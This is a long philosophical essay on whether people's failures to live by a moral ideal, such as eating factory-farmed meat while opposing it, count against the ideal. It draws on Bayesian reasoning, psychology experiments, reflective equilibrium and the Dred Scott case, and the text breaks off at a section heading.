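Hanson makes a more ambitious claim in *Moral Choices Reveal Preferences*. He argues that a set of consistent moral choices implies a set of moral preferences, which include all the moral values that matter to the person choosing. If the choices are inconsistent, he says, we can see them as the result of consistent preferences plus avoidable error. Suppose the woman signs a petition against factory farms and then buys sausages. An observer who counts the purchase as the error will say that she values animals'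 welfare, and one who counts the signature as the error will say that she doesn't. Her choices alone don't show which is the error, and there is a mathematical proof that behaviour cannot determine an agent's goals without assumptions about how the agent goes wrong.

### How many lapses count against sincerity

Suppose an observer watches what a woman eats to judge whether she sincerely opposes eating factory-farmed meat, as she claims. He considers only two possibilities, with invented numbers for each. If she is sincere but weak, she eats the meat at 30% of the meals where she could easily have something else. If she is pretending, she eats it at 90% of such meals. Before watching her, he thinks it 70% likely that she is sincere.

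Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, is easiest to apply using odds. His odds that she is sincere start at 70 to 30, or about 2.33. After each meal, he takes the probability of what he saw if she is sincere, divides it by the probability of the same thing if she is pretending, and multiplies his odds by the result.

- A lapse multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.9, or 1/3.
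- A meal without the meat multiplies them by 0.7/0.1, or 7.

If she lapses at five meals out of ten, the odds become 2.33 × (1/3)⁵ × 7⁵, or about 161 to 1. The table gives the probability for this record and some worse ones.

| Lapses in ten meals | Probability that she is sincere |
|---|---|
| 5 | 99.4% |
| 6 | 88% |
| 7 | 27% |
| 8 | 1.7% |
| 9 | 0.08% |

Seeing her lapse at five of ten meals should raise his confidence that she is sincere from 70% to over 99%. A pretender of this kind would lapse exactly five times in ten only about 0.15% of the time, whereas a sincere person would do so about 10% of the time. The five meals without meat are stronger evidence for her sincerity than the five with meat are against it, and a critic who recorded only the lapses would miss that evidence.

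The calculation treats each meal as independent evidence, which may be wrong. If the woman paid for a fortnight of canteen lunches at once, ten lunches may reflect a single decision, and a single lapse would lower the probability only from 70% to 44%. The example also assumes that the pretender is rather careless. A pretender careful enough to lapse at only 30% of meals would look exactly like the sincere person.

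A more serious problem is that the observer has not considered sincere people who lapse often. Suppose some of them lapse at 90% of meals, like the father who smokes a pack a day and means it when he tells his son not to. They are as likely as the pretender to lapse at any given meal, so the observer's odds between the two explanations stay the same however many meals he watches.

Suppose he now divides his original 70% into 40% for the mildly weak person and 30% for the very weak one, and leaves 30% for the pretender. After nine lapses in ten, he can practically rule out the mildly weak person, and the other two remain equally likely. The probability that the woman is sincere is therefore about 50%, compared with under 0.1% in the earlier calculation, even though she ate the same ten meals in both. This may be part of why Aikin and Aaltola disagree about how many lapses weakness of will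 can explain. They could agree about what a particular person eats and still disagree about how common sincere people with bad habits are.

### Telling weakness from pretence

To learn more, the observer needs to find an action that sincere but very weak people and pretenders would take at different rates. Paying to remove a temptation may be one such action. Suppose the woman buys a month of nonrefundable lunches in advance from a vegetarian kitchen. If 30% of sincere but very weak people would do this, and only 2% of pretenders, the purchase multiplies the odds that she is sincere by 15. Even odds would become 15 to 1, a probability of about 94%.

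If she doesn't buy the lunches, he learns much less, because most sincere people in the example don't buy them either. The odds fall to 0.70/0.98, or a probability of about 42%.

The 2% figure may be too low. If the woman's colleagues admire her for her principles and can see her collecting the lunches, a pretender might buy them to keep that admiration. If 15% of pretenders would pay then, the purchase raises the probability that she is sincere only to 67%. Even a purchase that nobody sees may have another explanation. If her doctor has told her to eat fewer sausages, paying for the lunches shows that she wants to stop eating meat, but not that she thinks eating it is wrong.

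Looking at what she does when nobody is watching avoids the first of these problems. The pretender skips meat at a tenth of her meals, presumably ones she eats with other people. Suppose she skips it at only 1% of the meals she eats alone, while the very weak but sincere person skips it at 10% of hers. If the two possibilities were equally likely at first, a single dinner of lentils eaten alone raises the probability that she is sincere to about 91%. This evidence is hard to get, though a flatmate or receipts might help.

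A private lapse is harder to interpret, because how people behave when nobody can check on them depends a good deal on the situation. *The truth about lies* (2019), a meta-analysis, combines the results of many experiments in which participants could cheat. In some, participants rolled a die in private and reported the result. In others, they reported how many number puzzles they had solved. A similar percentage lied in each kind of task, but the liars lied to a considerably greater degree about the die. People who happened to get the die probably valued honesty no less than those who got the puzzles.

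Guilt also seems to be a sign of sincerity, though an imperfect one. A pretender who is not caught has nothing to feel guilty about, but guilt is easy to fake, and people can feel it about standards that are not really their own. *When combining injunctive and descriptive norms strengthens the hypocrisy effect* (Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues, 2022) describes a questionnaire that asks people how members of their own group think they should behave towards a group that suffers discrimination, and then how they would in fact behave. People who notice a gap between the two tend to report guilt and other unpleasant feelings, even though the standard comes from other people. Similarly, if the woman works with vegetarians, she might feel guilty about eating a sausage without caring much about pigs.

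Making up for a lapse takes more sacrifice than regretting it, so it may be better evidence of what a person values. Someone who thinks eating meat is wrong but eats it at a barbecue might then give money to an animal sanctuary, or go without meat for the rest of the week. *Influences of past moral behavior* (Ferguson, 2024) reviews research on how one moral or immoral act affects the next, including work on compensation, where people make up for what they did, and on "moral licensing", where a good act seems to leave people freer to do a bad one. The two can look alike from outside, since someone who donates and eats steak every month may be making amends for the last steak or giving themselves permission for the next.

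All of this evidence concerns what the woman actually does. Jessica Taylor, who has written on AI alignment and philosophy, suggests a wider test that she calls "conditional revealed preference". A claim about someone's real values should predict what they would do in substantially different situations as well as the present one, for example if they had other information or expected other people to behave differently. On this view, preferences are one part of a model of the whole person, so an observer should trust what the model implies about that person's preferences only if it is good in other respects.

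The observer can compare how a sincere but weak person and a pretender would each act in the woman's place if circumstances changed. If the canteen began to serve a decent lentil stew at the same price, the sincere person would probably eat less meat, while the pretender would go on choosing by taste. The sincere person would also be more upset than the pretender to learn that her "farm fresh" sausages came from a factory farm. But both might give up meat if all their colleagues did, so that change would not help much to tell them apart. The useful changes remove only the supposed cause of the lapses, such as temptation, ignorance or cost.

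Taylor uses hypotheticals to find out what somebody wants, not to attack a claim as the critics in Anderson and colleagues' examples do. Extreme situations are still a poor guide to a person's values, because what she would do in them may depend more on the pressure than on those values.

Hypothetical choices also have the drawback that nobody can observe them. The observer could ask the woman what she would do, but she might not know. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* describes someone who wants apples today and expects to want them tomorrow, when in fact she will be bored of them and want oranges. It concludes that it's better to assess preferences over time than at a single moment.

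Asking people about their plans can also change what they do. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests of what happens when researchers ask people whether they intend or expect to do something. The question alone made people slightly more likely to do it, by about 0.24 standard deviations. So an observer who asks the woman whether she plans to eat less meat, and then watches what she eats, has already influenced her behavior a little.

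### What people change when shown their own inconsistency

Social psychologists have gone further and deliberately confronted people with their inconsistency. They usually start from Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they do, and try to reduce it. *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* gives the example of someone who strongly disapproves of the meat industry but eats pork chops at a family dinner. According to the theory, what is hardest to change tends to stay, and the person adjusts other things to fit it. She can't undo the dinner, so she can adjust what she eats next, her opinion of the meat industry, or how much she thinks one dinner matters.

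In the first "induced hypocrisy" experiment, Aronson, Fried and Stone had college students persuade others that condoms were important for preventing AIDS and think about times when they had failed to use one themselves (*Overcoming denial and increasing the intention to use condoms*, 1991). *Being Together in a Situation of Induced Hypocrisy* (Fointiat, 2008) explains the design, which two later experiments shared. The researchers separately varied whether participants argued publicly for the behaviour and whether they thought about their own failures. Of the four resulting groups, only the one that did both had a reason to feel hypocritical.

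In 1991, the students who did both expressed a stronger intention to use condoms than the other groups. Stone and colleagues repeated the test in 1994 but measured conduct, and Fointiat reports that the hypocrisy group bought more condoms than each of the other three. Dickerson and colleagues (1992), in *Using cognitive dissonance to encourage water conservation*, tried the same approach on people at a university swimming pool. Those who publicly committed to saving water and also answered questions about how they had wasted it then took significantly shorter showers than a control group, but those who did only one of these things did not.

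Later research mostly supports the basic effect. In *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy*, Priolo, Pelt and colleagues (2019) combined 29 published and nine unpublished studies. They found that the procedure strengthened people's intentions to do what they had recommended and led them to do it more. Too few studies had measured discomfort to show whether it caused the effect. Contrary to the early experiments, they also found signs that recalling one's failures could be enough without a public statement. The public statement may still help, since in another comparison the effect was moderate in 16 studies that made the standard prominent and weak or undetectable in 19 that did not.

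Many of these studies measured only intentions, and Mauduy and colleagues note that measures of behaviour are less common. Intentions are easier to change than behaviour. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* combined 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions by an average of 0.66 standard deviations, and found that behaviour changed by only 0.36 standard deviations. People may also report intentions they don't have. In *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors*, wording designed to cause dissonance raised average intentions from 4.55 to 4.75. People who scored higher on the dissonance questions also reported stronger intentions, which fits the researchers' suspicion that participants felt they ought to give a higher rating.

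When people change their conduct in these experiments, that is evidence, though not proof, that they held the value all along. A student who was only pretending to care about condoms would have had no reason to buy some. But Fried, who had worked on the 1991 study, found in 1998 that a small change in the procedure could produce a different reaction. Her participants argued for recycling and then recalled times when they had failed to recycle. When the procedure identified them personally with these failures, it had no significant effect on their behaviour. A second study suggested that they did feel dissonance, but reduced it by deciding that recycling was less important.

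If participants in Fried's experiments were identified at random, as is usual in such experiments, the groups would have valued recycling about equally beforehand, and any systematic difference afterwards would come from the procedure. It would then be a mistake to infer from the results that the identified participants had never cared much about recycling. People with similar values can evidently respond to the same inconsistency by improving their conduct or by lowering their standards, depending on how someone points it out.

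People can also respond to their own hypocrisy by playing down the importance of what they did or by making excuses for it. *Saying, But Not Doing* studies the first response, called trivialisation, and *Justifying our own counter-normative behaviors as a route for hypocrisy reduction?* studies the second. Fointiat also mentions her own finding that the procedure did not work when participants recalled many serious failures. If that holds generally, the people with the most to change, such as those who eat meat most days, may be the least likely to change.

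Even when conduct improves, it is not clear which value is responsible. One explanation is that most people think of themselves as decent and competent, and noticing their own hypocrisy threatens this self-image. In that case, a student who buys condoms after the experiment has shown that he wants to practise what he preaches, and he might have reacted the same way if he had preached something else.

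He may also be responding to what other people approve of. Fointiat observes that researchers in this area first described participants as arguing for something they believed, and later as arguing for something socially approved. In her own experiment on obeying traffic rules, at a French university, she measured how many participants then agreed to hand out flyers for a prevention campaign.

| What participants did first | Agreed to hand out flyers |
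|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 of 25 |
| Wrote an argument for obeying the rules | 6 of 24 |
| Wrote an argument, then listed their own violations | 8 of 24 |
| Worked out arguments as a group, then listed their own violations | 14 of 22 |

The usual procedure, in the third row, persuaded only two more people than writing an argument did, which could easily be chance. The large increase came when participants had discussed the rules together. Fointiat suggests that the discussion made social approval more noticeable. It is hard to know how much hypocrisy contributed to the increase, though, because no group discussed the rules without also listing violations.

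Mauduy and colleagues left out their participants' own professed values almost entirely. They told students at a French university about a supposed survey of fellow students. One group read that most students did not discriminate against French people of foreign origin, a second read that most students disapproved of such discrimination, and a third read both. All three groups then recalled occasions when they had avoided, criticised or stared at a foreigner. A control group neither read about the survey nor recalled such occasions. In the final sample of 80 students, those in the control group offered an average of 10.5 minutes of their time to an anti-discrimination association, while the other three groups averaged 30, 25.5 and 45 minutes, respectively.

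The students also played a computer game in which they threw a ball to three other players, one of them black. The black player received 29.8% of their throws in the control group and only slightly more, 32.4%, in the group that read both results. The predicted trend across the groups was not statistically significant, although two other measures from the game gave clearer results. No group read about the survey without also recalling their lapses, so the extra minutes could be a response to learning what other students think. If so, they would be weak evidence of what these students valued before the study.

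### Meat-eaters and the minds of animals

People who eat meat can also reduce the conflict by changing their view of the animal. *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* summarises two studies that Bastian and colleagues published in 2012. In the first, people rated 32 kinds of animal. The more mind they attributed to an animal, the less edible they considered it (a correlation of −0.42) and the more morally wrong they thought eating it would be (a correlation of 0.80).

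The first correlation could simply mean that people avoid eating animals they consider intelligent. The second study tested whether an animal's use as food also affects how much mind people attribute to it. Meat-eaters rated the minds of two animals, one they believed would live as a grazing animal and one they believed was being raised for meat. They attributed about 0.4 standard deviations less mind to the animal raised for meat.

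*Animals Like Us* describes a study by Loughnan and colleagues in which eating meat led people to give animals lower moral standing and, indirectly, to see them as less able to feel pain. Aaltola cites evidence that merely describing animals as "food" makes people think they are less capable of suffering.

Psychologists usually interpret these results as motivated denial, and if they are right, the denial is a clue to what meat-eaters value. Someone who saw nothing wrong in killing creatures with minds would have no need to play down the minds of sheep. The correlation of 0.80 fits this, since it suggests that participants linked an animal's mind with the wrongness of eating it. On this reading, the woman's remark that chickens barely notice anything is some evidence that their awareness matters to her.

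But it is weak evidence about any one person. An average difference of 0.4 standard deviations is compatible with many people changing their ratings very little, and someone may think poorly of chickens because she has read about them or has never given them any thought. The experiments also suggest that asking her may not reveal her considered opinion, because her answer may depend on whether the question reminds her of food, so it is probably better to ask when there is no food in front of her.

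## Why a contradiction does not say which side should give way

The woman and her friend both eat factory-farmed meat most days, and it can still be true that they ought to give it up. He might tell her that it makes no sense to believe this while they go on eating it, but people can have an obligation they don't meet. Otherwise, nobody could ever break one. A driver who goes through a red light, for example, breaks the rule about red lights without showing that there is no such rule.

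Logicians who study obligation allow for this. In the standard system, people ought to do something if they do it in every acceptable version of the world, and the actual world may not be one of the acceptable versions. To get a contradiction, the friend has to add that the way they actually behave is acceptable. The conflict therefore involves three claims:

1. We ought not to eat factory-farmed meat.
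2. We eat factory-farmed meat.
3. What we do is permissible.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. The second is a fact about what they have eaten, and eating something else tomorrow wouldn't settle whether yesterday's dinner was permissible. So they have to reject the claim that they ought not to eat the meat, reject the claim that what they do is permissible, or narrow the first claim until it no longer covers what they do. Narrowing works only if the new exception covers the meals they actually ate. If they decide that buying the meat is wrong only when something else costs no more, the exception doesn't cover the sausages they bought when cheaper lentils were available.

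The friend combines the fact about their dinners with the claim that what they do is permissible, and concludes that eating the meat is not wrong. The woman can combine the same fact with her ideal and conclude that what they do is not permissible. Both arguments are valid, but she has stated her ideal, whereas he has left his premise unstated. His premise is also very close to his conclusion. Since what they do is eat this meat, "what we do is permissible" just means that it is permissible for them to eat it.

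He needs a separate reason to believe this. He could say that whatever most decent people regularly do is permissible. That would give him a real argument, but generally respected people have regularly done terrible things. Chief Justice Roger Taney used the conduct of America's slaveholding founders to settle what their ideal of equality meant, and Abraham Lincoln and Frederick Douglass refused to do the same.

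Some philosophers do describe hypocrisy as a direct inconsistency. *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency* holds that it involves a pair of conflicting actions or attitudes that express what the hypocrite values or claims to value. On this view, the woman's remark and her purchase may conflict because the remark expresses concern for pigs and the purchase expresses indifference to them. This still doesn't help the friend, because the conflict gives her no more reason to give up the concern than the indifference.

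### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have a standard method for resolving conflicts between general principles and particular judgments. The encyclopedia entry *Goodman, Nelson (1906–1998)* quotes the philosopher Nelson Goodman's description of how it works in logic. People change a rule when it allows an inference they cannot accept, and they give up an inference when it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. Goodman admitted that this is circular, since the rules and inferences justify each other, but he thought that bringing them into agreement was all justification could be.

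Goodman was concerned with the inferences people accept, not every inference they make. After five reds in a row at roulette, many gamblers conclude that black is due. Most would presumably drop this conclusion if they learned that earlier spins don't affect the next one, so their inference is no reason to revise the rules of probability.

In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999; first edition 1971) applies the method to morality and calls its end point "reflective equilibrium". He starts from considered judgments, those people make in good conditions for judging, and sets aside judgments they make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain one way or the other. He then looks for principles that would lead someone to make the remaining judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, either may change. A person reaches equilibrium when she has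 weighed the alternatives and her principles and judgments fit together.

Rawls compares describing our sense of justice with describing a native speaker's sense of grammar, which helps to explain why his method doesn't use behaviour as an input. People often start sentences that they don't finish and use verbs that don't match their subjects. A linguist who wrote a grammar to fit every recorded utterance would have to count these slips as correct English. She can instead play a sentence back to the speaker and ask whether it sounds right. Rawls says only that people ordinarily have "some desire" to act on their judgments of justice, so his method doesn't require them to succeed.

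Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, gives a more basic reason for starting from judgments. He argues that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, which leaves little choice but to appeal to human judgment of some kind. The fact that the woman ate sausages on Thursday is morally neutral, so it can affect her principles only through a judgment that it expresses or prompts. If she buys them because she has thought about it and sees nothing wrong with it, her purchase expresses a judgment. She might also try to live without meat for a year, see what it does to her family, and come to think that her rule was too strict. Either judgment can count against the ideal. But if her only judgment in favour of the sausages is one she makes at the counter, when she is hungry and wants them, it is the kind that Rawls sets aside.

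According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Joseph Raz objects that a lack of confidence in a judgment is no reason to exclude it before the process begins. The entry gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who is faintly drawn to equality. If he discarded every judgment he felt unsure of, he would lose the ones most likely to improve his views. A thought that occurs to the woman only while she is eating might be just as valuable, so it seems better to give such judgments less weight than to ignore them.

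The method also leaves open how much she may change. In a narrow equilibrium, she would only tidy up the views she already has. Rawls prefers a wide one, in which she also considers rival principles and the arguments for them, and her views may change radically. Neither version has a general rule for whether the principle or the judgment should go. According to *Reflective Equilibrium*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, a person decides each case by what seems most likely to be correct on due consideration. Peter Singer has complained that a method this accommodating is close to vacuous. T. M. Scanlon replies that it excludes the idea that any class of judgments is justified in advance or can be left out. That rules out the friend's argument, which treats their habits as justified in advance, but the woman still needs ways to decide which of her views is more likely to be correct.

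### Whether she calls the lapse a failure

She could ask herself whether, on reflection, she regards eating the meat as a failure. Harry Frankfurt's essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982), explains why this might matter. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat a sausage, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's desires. Frankfurt is mainly interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to move her to act.

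Frankfurt illustrates this with three drug addicts who have the same addiction and take the same drug. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", has no preference about which of his desires wins. An observer who recorded only how often they took the drug could not tell them apart.

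Frankfurt was writing about free will, but his distinction also applies to the woman. If she wishes that her concern for pigs had stopped her from buying the sausages, she is like the unwilling addict, and she already denies that buying them is permissible. If she thinks it over calmly and is happy with her purchase, she probably doesn't hold the ideal she professes.

Gary Watson objects in "Free Agency" (1975) that second-order volitions are just more desires, and that adding them to a conflict only increases "the number of contenders". The woman wants the sausage, and she also wants not to act on that desire, but why should the second desire count as more her own than the first? She might not care which of her second-order desires wins, and appealing to a third order would raise the same question. Frankfurt had tried to prevent this regress by saying that a person can identify "decisively"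 with a desire, so that no further question arises. Watson replies that this is either arbitrary or an admission that identifying with a desire is something other than having a higher-order desire about it.

Watson bases his own account on the difference between wanting and valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet without seeing anything good about doing so. Watson takes a person's values to be the principles and ends she would put forward as part of a good and defensible life when she is calm and not deceiving herself. He mentions calm because a desire can temporarily change what someone is inclined to call good. The woman may sincerely think at the counter that one sausage is fine, although she thought otherwise an hour earlier and will again an hour later. Watson also holds that if a supposed value never inclined someone to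 do anything, even in suitable circumstances, that would count against their having it.

Watson seems to have the stronger argument, and his account also explains why guilt can mislead. He describes a man whose upbringing has left him with an aversion to divorce, although he sees no justification for staying married. If the man got divorced, he might feel guilty and call it a failure. Someone who accepted that description would conclude that he ought to have stayed married, even though he himself judges that he had no reason to.

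Calm reflection doesn't fully solve this problem, because upbringing can shape judgments as well as feelings. Watson asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions its members from birth, might want exactly the desires they have. He raises this as a difficulty for Frankfurt but concedes in a footnote that it also applies to his own account. Huckleberry Finn thinks he is doing wrong when he helps Jim escape from slavery, so he too would call the better side of his conflict a failure. The woman's verdict on her lapses is therefore good evidence of which value she holds, but much weaker evidence that the value is correct.

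### Which side self-interest explains better

If a person would have reached a judgment whether or not it was true, her reaching it is little evidence that it is true, though it might still be correct. Suppose that 90% of people would think their usual dinner permissible if it was, and that 85% would still think so if it was wrong, because they like it. Learning that somebody thinks her dinner permissible then multiplies the odds that it is by 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. A 50% probability would rise only to about 51%.

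This seems to count against the claim that eating factory-farmed meat is permissible. Sausages are cheap and pleasant to eat, and the experiments in which people attributed less mind to animals raised for meat suggest that what people eat can affect what they believe about it.

But professing an ideal can also be in someone's interest. Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson argue in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018) that people often act from selfish motives while believing, and telling others, that their motives are nobler. On their account, this self-deception is useful because people can hide a motive more easily if they are unaware of it. They see much charitable giving, for example, as partly a way of looking generous. The woman may likewise condemn factory farming because her colleagues admire people who do. If so, what she eats may be a better guide to what she cares about than what she says.

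Simler and Hanson may well be right about many people's motives, but it doesn't follow that the ideals are mistaken, and the same suspicion applies to conduct. If her wish to be admired is a reason to distrust her judgment that eating the meat is wrong, her wish for a cheap and tasty dinner is also a reason to distrust her judgment that it is permissible. Rawls sets aside judgments from which people stand to gain "one way or the other", which would rule out both of hers. A critic who favours the conduct would have to show that self-interest distorts the ideal more.

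In this case, it probably distorts the ideal less. She can gain admiration by condemning factory farming only if other people already admire those who condemn it, so a critic would also have to explain why they do. Self-interest may explain why people admire a colleague who is generous to them, but they have much less to gain from her sparing a pig.

In *A Theory of Hypocrisy* (2015), Schwitzgebel doubts that strategy alone accounts for hypocrisy. He suggests another explanation, though not a complete one, which is that people also aim to be about as good as those around them. They may misjudge how good that is, especially where a norm matters to them, because they notice so many violations. Someone who works in a tax office sees how often people cheat, and an environmentalist notices every large car on the road. If people largely copy what they take to be average behaviour, a widespread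 habit may reflect very few independent judgments that it is permissible.

Asking which side serves a person's self-interest misleads when the convenient side is also the correct one. Suppose a nurse says that a good nurse never rests while a patient wants something, and her colleagues admire her for it, but she still takes her breaks. Self-interest explains the breaks, and it also explains the ideal if she likes being admired, but neither explanation shows whether she should take the breaks. A tired nurse makes more mistakes, so the breaks are probably right.

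### Whether the value has support apart from its advocates

The nurse's breaks are defensible because of a fact about tiredness that doesn't depend on anybody's motives. *Hufflepuff Cynicism on Hypocrisy*, a forum post, gives another example of the same point. Its writer has no driving licence and feels awkward advising other people to get one. But whether the writer has a licence is almost irrelevant to whether other people should get one, since they can work out for themselves how often they would drive.

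According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Norman Daniels proposed that for support to be independent, the background theories someone uses to support a moral principle should not rest on the same judgments as the principle itself. Otherwise, she counts those judgments twice. The woman would do this if she argued that factory farming is wrong because pigs have rights, and that pigs must have rights because factory farming is wrong.

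She can do better by arguing from two premises. The first is that pigs feel pain, which she can learn from research on their brains and behaviour. The second is that it is wrong to cause great pain for a small benefit, which she can test against cases involving dogs or children. Neither premise relies on her judgment about factory farms or on what anyone eats. The friend should also look for independent support. If he defends what they do as permissible only because everyone does it, he has just repeated the fact they were arguing about. If he can show that the farms in question cause little suffering, he has given a good reason to reject or narrow her ideal.

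Daniels's condition seems useful as a check because people can argue in a circle without noticing, though Michael DePaul thinks it is unnecessary. He argues that a person who invented her background beliefs to fit her moral judgments would not be following the method of reflective equilibrium.

It would be a mistake, though, to drop every value that someone can't independently support. A man who thinks it wrong to mock the dead may have no reason to give except that it seems wrong. If he sometimes laughs at a cruel joke about a dead neighbour, a clever friend could argue that he should give up the scruple, since the dead can't hear. But arguments have to stop somewhere, and the premise that causing great pain for a small benefit is wrong may eventually rest on a similar judgment. Arguing well also doesn't make someone right, and people with the time and education to produce arguments may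 find them for whatever they already do.

### Whether people can live by it

If people have seriously tried to live by an ideal and failed, that is a better reason to give it up than the mere fact that people violate it, because "ought implies can". But about half of the American vegetarians in the study that Buttlar and Pauer cite had apparently never gone back to meat, which suggests that the diet is difficult for many people but not impossible. Someone who wanted to narrow the ideal could look at who gave up and why. If most of them had a particular illness, for instance, that would support an exception for people with that illness, but not for people who simply like meat.

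Some ideals are worth keeping even though nobody can fully live by them. No surgeon can go through a career without making a mistake. If a hospital therefore stopped treating mistakes as failures, its surgeons would have less reason to find out what had gone wrong, and more patients would die. The hospital shouldn't blame a surgeon for failing to be perfect, but it can still judge each operation against a perfect one.

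Looking at individuals can also mislead when an ideal depends on cooperation, as it does for the passengers in Aikin's train robbery.

### Who is harmed by a mistake

The woman may still be unsure after all this, but she has to decide what to eat in the meantime. She can compare the consequences of being wrong in each direction. If she drops the ideal and it was correct, pigs go on suffering for her dinners. If she keeps it and lives by it, but it was mistaken, she has gone without some sausages unnecessarily.

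Suppose she thinks it only 40% likely that eating the meat is wrong. She rates the harm of eating it, if it is wrong, at 100, and the loss from giving it up needlessly at 5. The expected harm of dropping the ideal is 0.4 × 100, or 40, and the expected loss from living by it is 0.6 × 5, or 3. With these invented numbers, she should avoid the meat even though she thinks it is probably permissible. She should eat it only if the probability that it is wrong falls below about 5%.

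This is a reason to act as if the ideal were correct, but not to believe that it is. The woman is also likely to underestimate the harm to the pigs if she drops the ideal too easily, because she will notice every sausage she goes without, but the pigs can't complain to her.

A comparison of harms can go badly wrong when the estimate of harm comes from the ideal itself. A town's official creed might require the authorities to silence heretics because heresy leads souls to eternal punishment, while in practice the townspeople leave their heretical neighbours alone. If they accept the creed's account of the harms, eternal punishment outweighs any suffering that persecution could cause, so they will conclude that they should start persecuting. Their practice is much better than their ideal, but they could learn this only by asking whether they have any reason apart from the creed to believe in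 the punishment. The woman's estimate is less vulnerable because even people who see nothing wrong with factory farming can check whether pigs suffer there.

### Dropping every violated ideal

These questions take time to answer, and a society could avoid them by dropping any ideal that its members regularly violate. This policy would eliminate some bad ideals, such as the town's creed. But it would apply equally to good ones, so people could abolish a good norm they disliked by breaking it often enough.

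Lowering an ideal to match behavior could also lower it again and again. Suppose people always achieve 90% of what they profess. If they profess to avoid factory-farmed meat at 100 meals out of 100, they avoid it at 90. If they then lower the ideal to 90, they avoid it at 81. After ten such revisions, the ideal covers only about 35 meals. Real people might not fall short by the same proportion each time, and the decline would stop if they reached a standard easy enough to meet. Still, the final standard would depend on how much effort they were willing to make, not on how pigs ought to be treated.

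An alternative is to look at what violators do to the norm besides breaking it. In *Reformative Hypocrisy, and Paying Close Enough Attention to Selectively Reward It* (2024), AI researcher Andrew Critch draws such a distinction for companies that warn about AI while building it. He considers a company that holds that nobody should be allowed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, without adequate regulation. No such regulation exists, and the company builds AGI anyway.

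Critch considers companies that build AGI while saying this should not be allowed. If such a company openly admits what it is doing and campaigns for regulation, he calls its hypocrisy "reformative". If it admits it but does nothing for regulation and tells everyone that regulation is hopeless, he calls its hypocrisy "erosive", because it weakens the norm that AGI should be regulated. Critch thinks the reformative company is clearly better than the erosive one, though both are honest about what they are doing. He thinks it may even be better than a company that refuses to build AGI at all, since it can use the money it makes to help stop what it objects to. He ranks both honest companies above dishonest ones, such as one that builds AGI secretly or one that publicly supports regulation while covertly sabotaging it.

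The same distinction applies to the woman. If she eats what the canteen serves, admits that she thinks it is wrong and campaigns for the canteen to offer something else, she may strengthen the norm. If she eats the same lunches but shrugs and says that nobody will ever give up meat, she weakens it. A policy of dropping violated ideals would treat both cases as equally damaging to the ideal.

Several readers objected to the name of *Reformative Hypocrisy*. One pointed out that a person who favours higher taxes but doesn't donate money to the government is not a hypocrite. This is right when the person's ideal is about what the law should be, because not donating doesn't violate that ideal. But Critch's company holds that nobody should be allowed to build AGI under present conditions. Building AGI is harder to reconcile with that view than keeping one's money is with supporting a general tax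 rise. The company would need to explain why its own work is an exception, or admit that the work should not be allowed either.

The larger difficulty is that a company can pretend to be reformative. Critch acknowledges that covert sabotage can pass for reform for a long time, and he recommends watching closely and rewarding only honesty backed by real action for reform. Outsiders could look for support that would hurt the company's business, such as backing a specific law that would restrict its own products. This test resembles the nonrefundable vegetarian lunches and has the same weakness, since a company may accept a moderate loss for a good reputation. Critch's claim that building the dangerous thing can do more good than refusing also depends on how much danger the building adds, and being honest about it does not reduce that danger.

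People can keep an ideal and still take violations of it seriously. University at Buffalo's *New theory explains moral reaction to hypocrisy* (2025) quotes Schaefer warning that societies without a norm against hypocrisy risk "crises of trust", because people who want to cooperate can't reliably tell who shares their norms. Dropping the ideal whenever someone violates it would not restore that trust.

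## An ideal kept against the practice: the Declaration of Independence and slavery

The American Declaration of Independence (1776) states that "all men are created equal" and have inalienable rights to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness. Slavery was then legal in all thirteen colonies, and many of the signers owned slaves. Americans argued about this gap until the Civil War. Chief Justice Roger Taney denied there was one, because he thought "all men" had never included black people. Alexander Stephens, the vice-president of the slaveholding Confederacy, thought the founders had believed in racial equality and had been wrong. Abraham Lincoln and Frederick Douglass thought the ideal covered everyone and was correct.

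### How Taney argued from the framers' conduct

Dred Scott was an enslaved man whose former master had taken him to live in Illinois, where slavery was illegal, and then in a free territory that later became Minnesota. He sued for his freedom, and in March 1857 the Supreme Court ruled against him, seven to two, in *Dred Scott v. Sandford*. Writing for the court, Taney held that the descendants of African slaves could not be citizens of the United States, so Scott had no right to sue in a federal court. Taney also held that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories.

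Taney said that his job was to interpret what the framers had written, not to decide whether it was just. He admitted that the Declaration's words "would seem to embrace the whole human family", and that people in 1857 would read a similar document that way. But he thought the framers had meant something narrower, and argued for this partly from how they had lived.

1. If "all men" included black people, the framers' conduct flagrantly contradicted the principle they asserted.
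2. The framers were great and honourable men, incapable of asserting principles that contradicted the ones they acted on.
3. So "all men" did not include black people.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. In effect, Taney claimed that the principle had an unstated exception. He was sure that the Declaration's framers knew how others would understand their words, and that nobody at the time misunderstood them.

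The friend uses the woman's dinners to argue that her ideal is false, while Taney uses the framers' slaveholding to argue that their ideal never applied to slaves. Taney's conclusion sounds more respectful, but like the friend, he treats the conduct as fixed and adjusts the ideal to fit it.

### Whether the framers could contradict themselves

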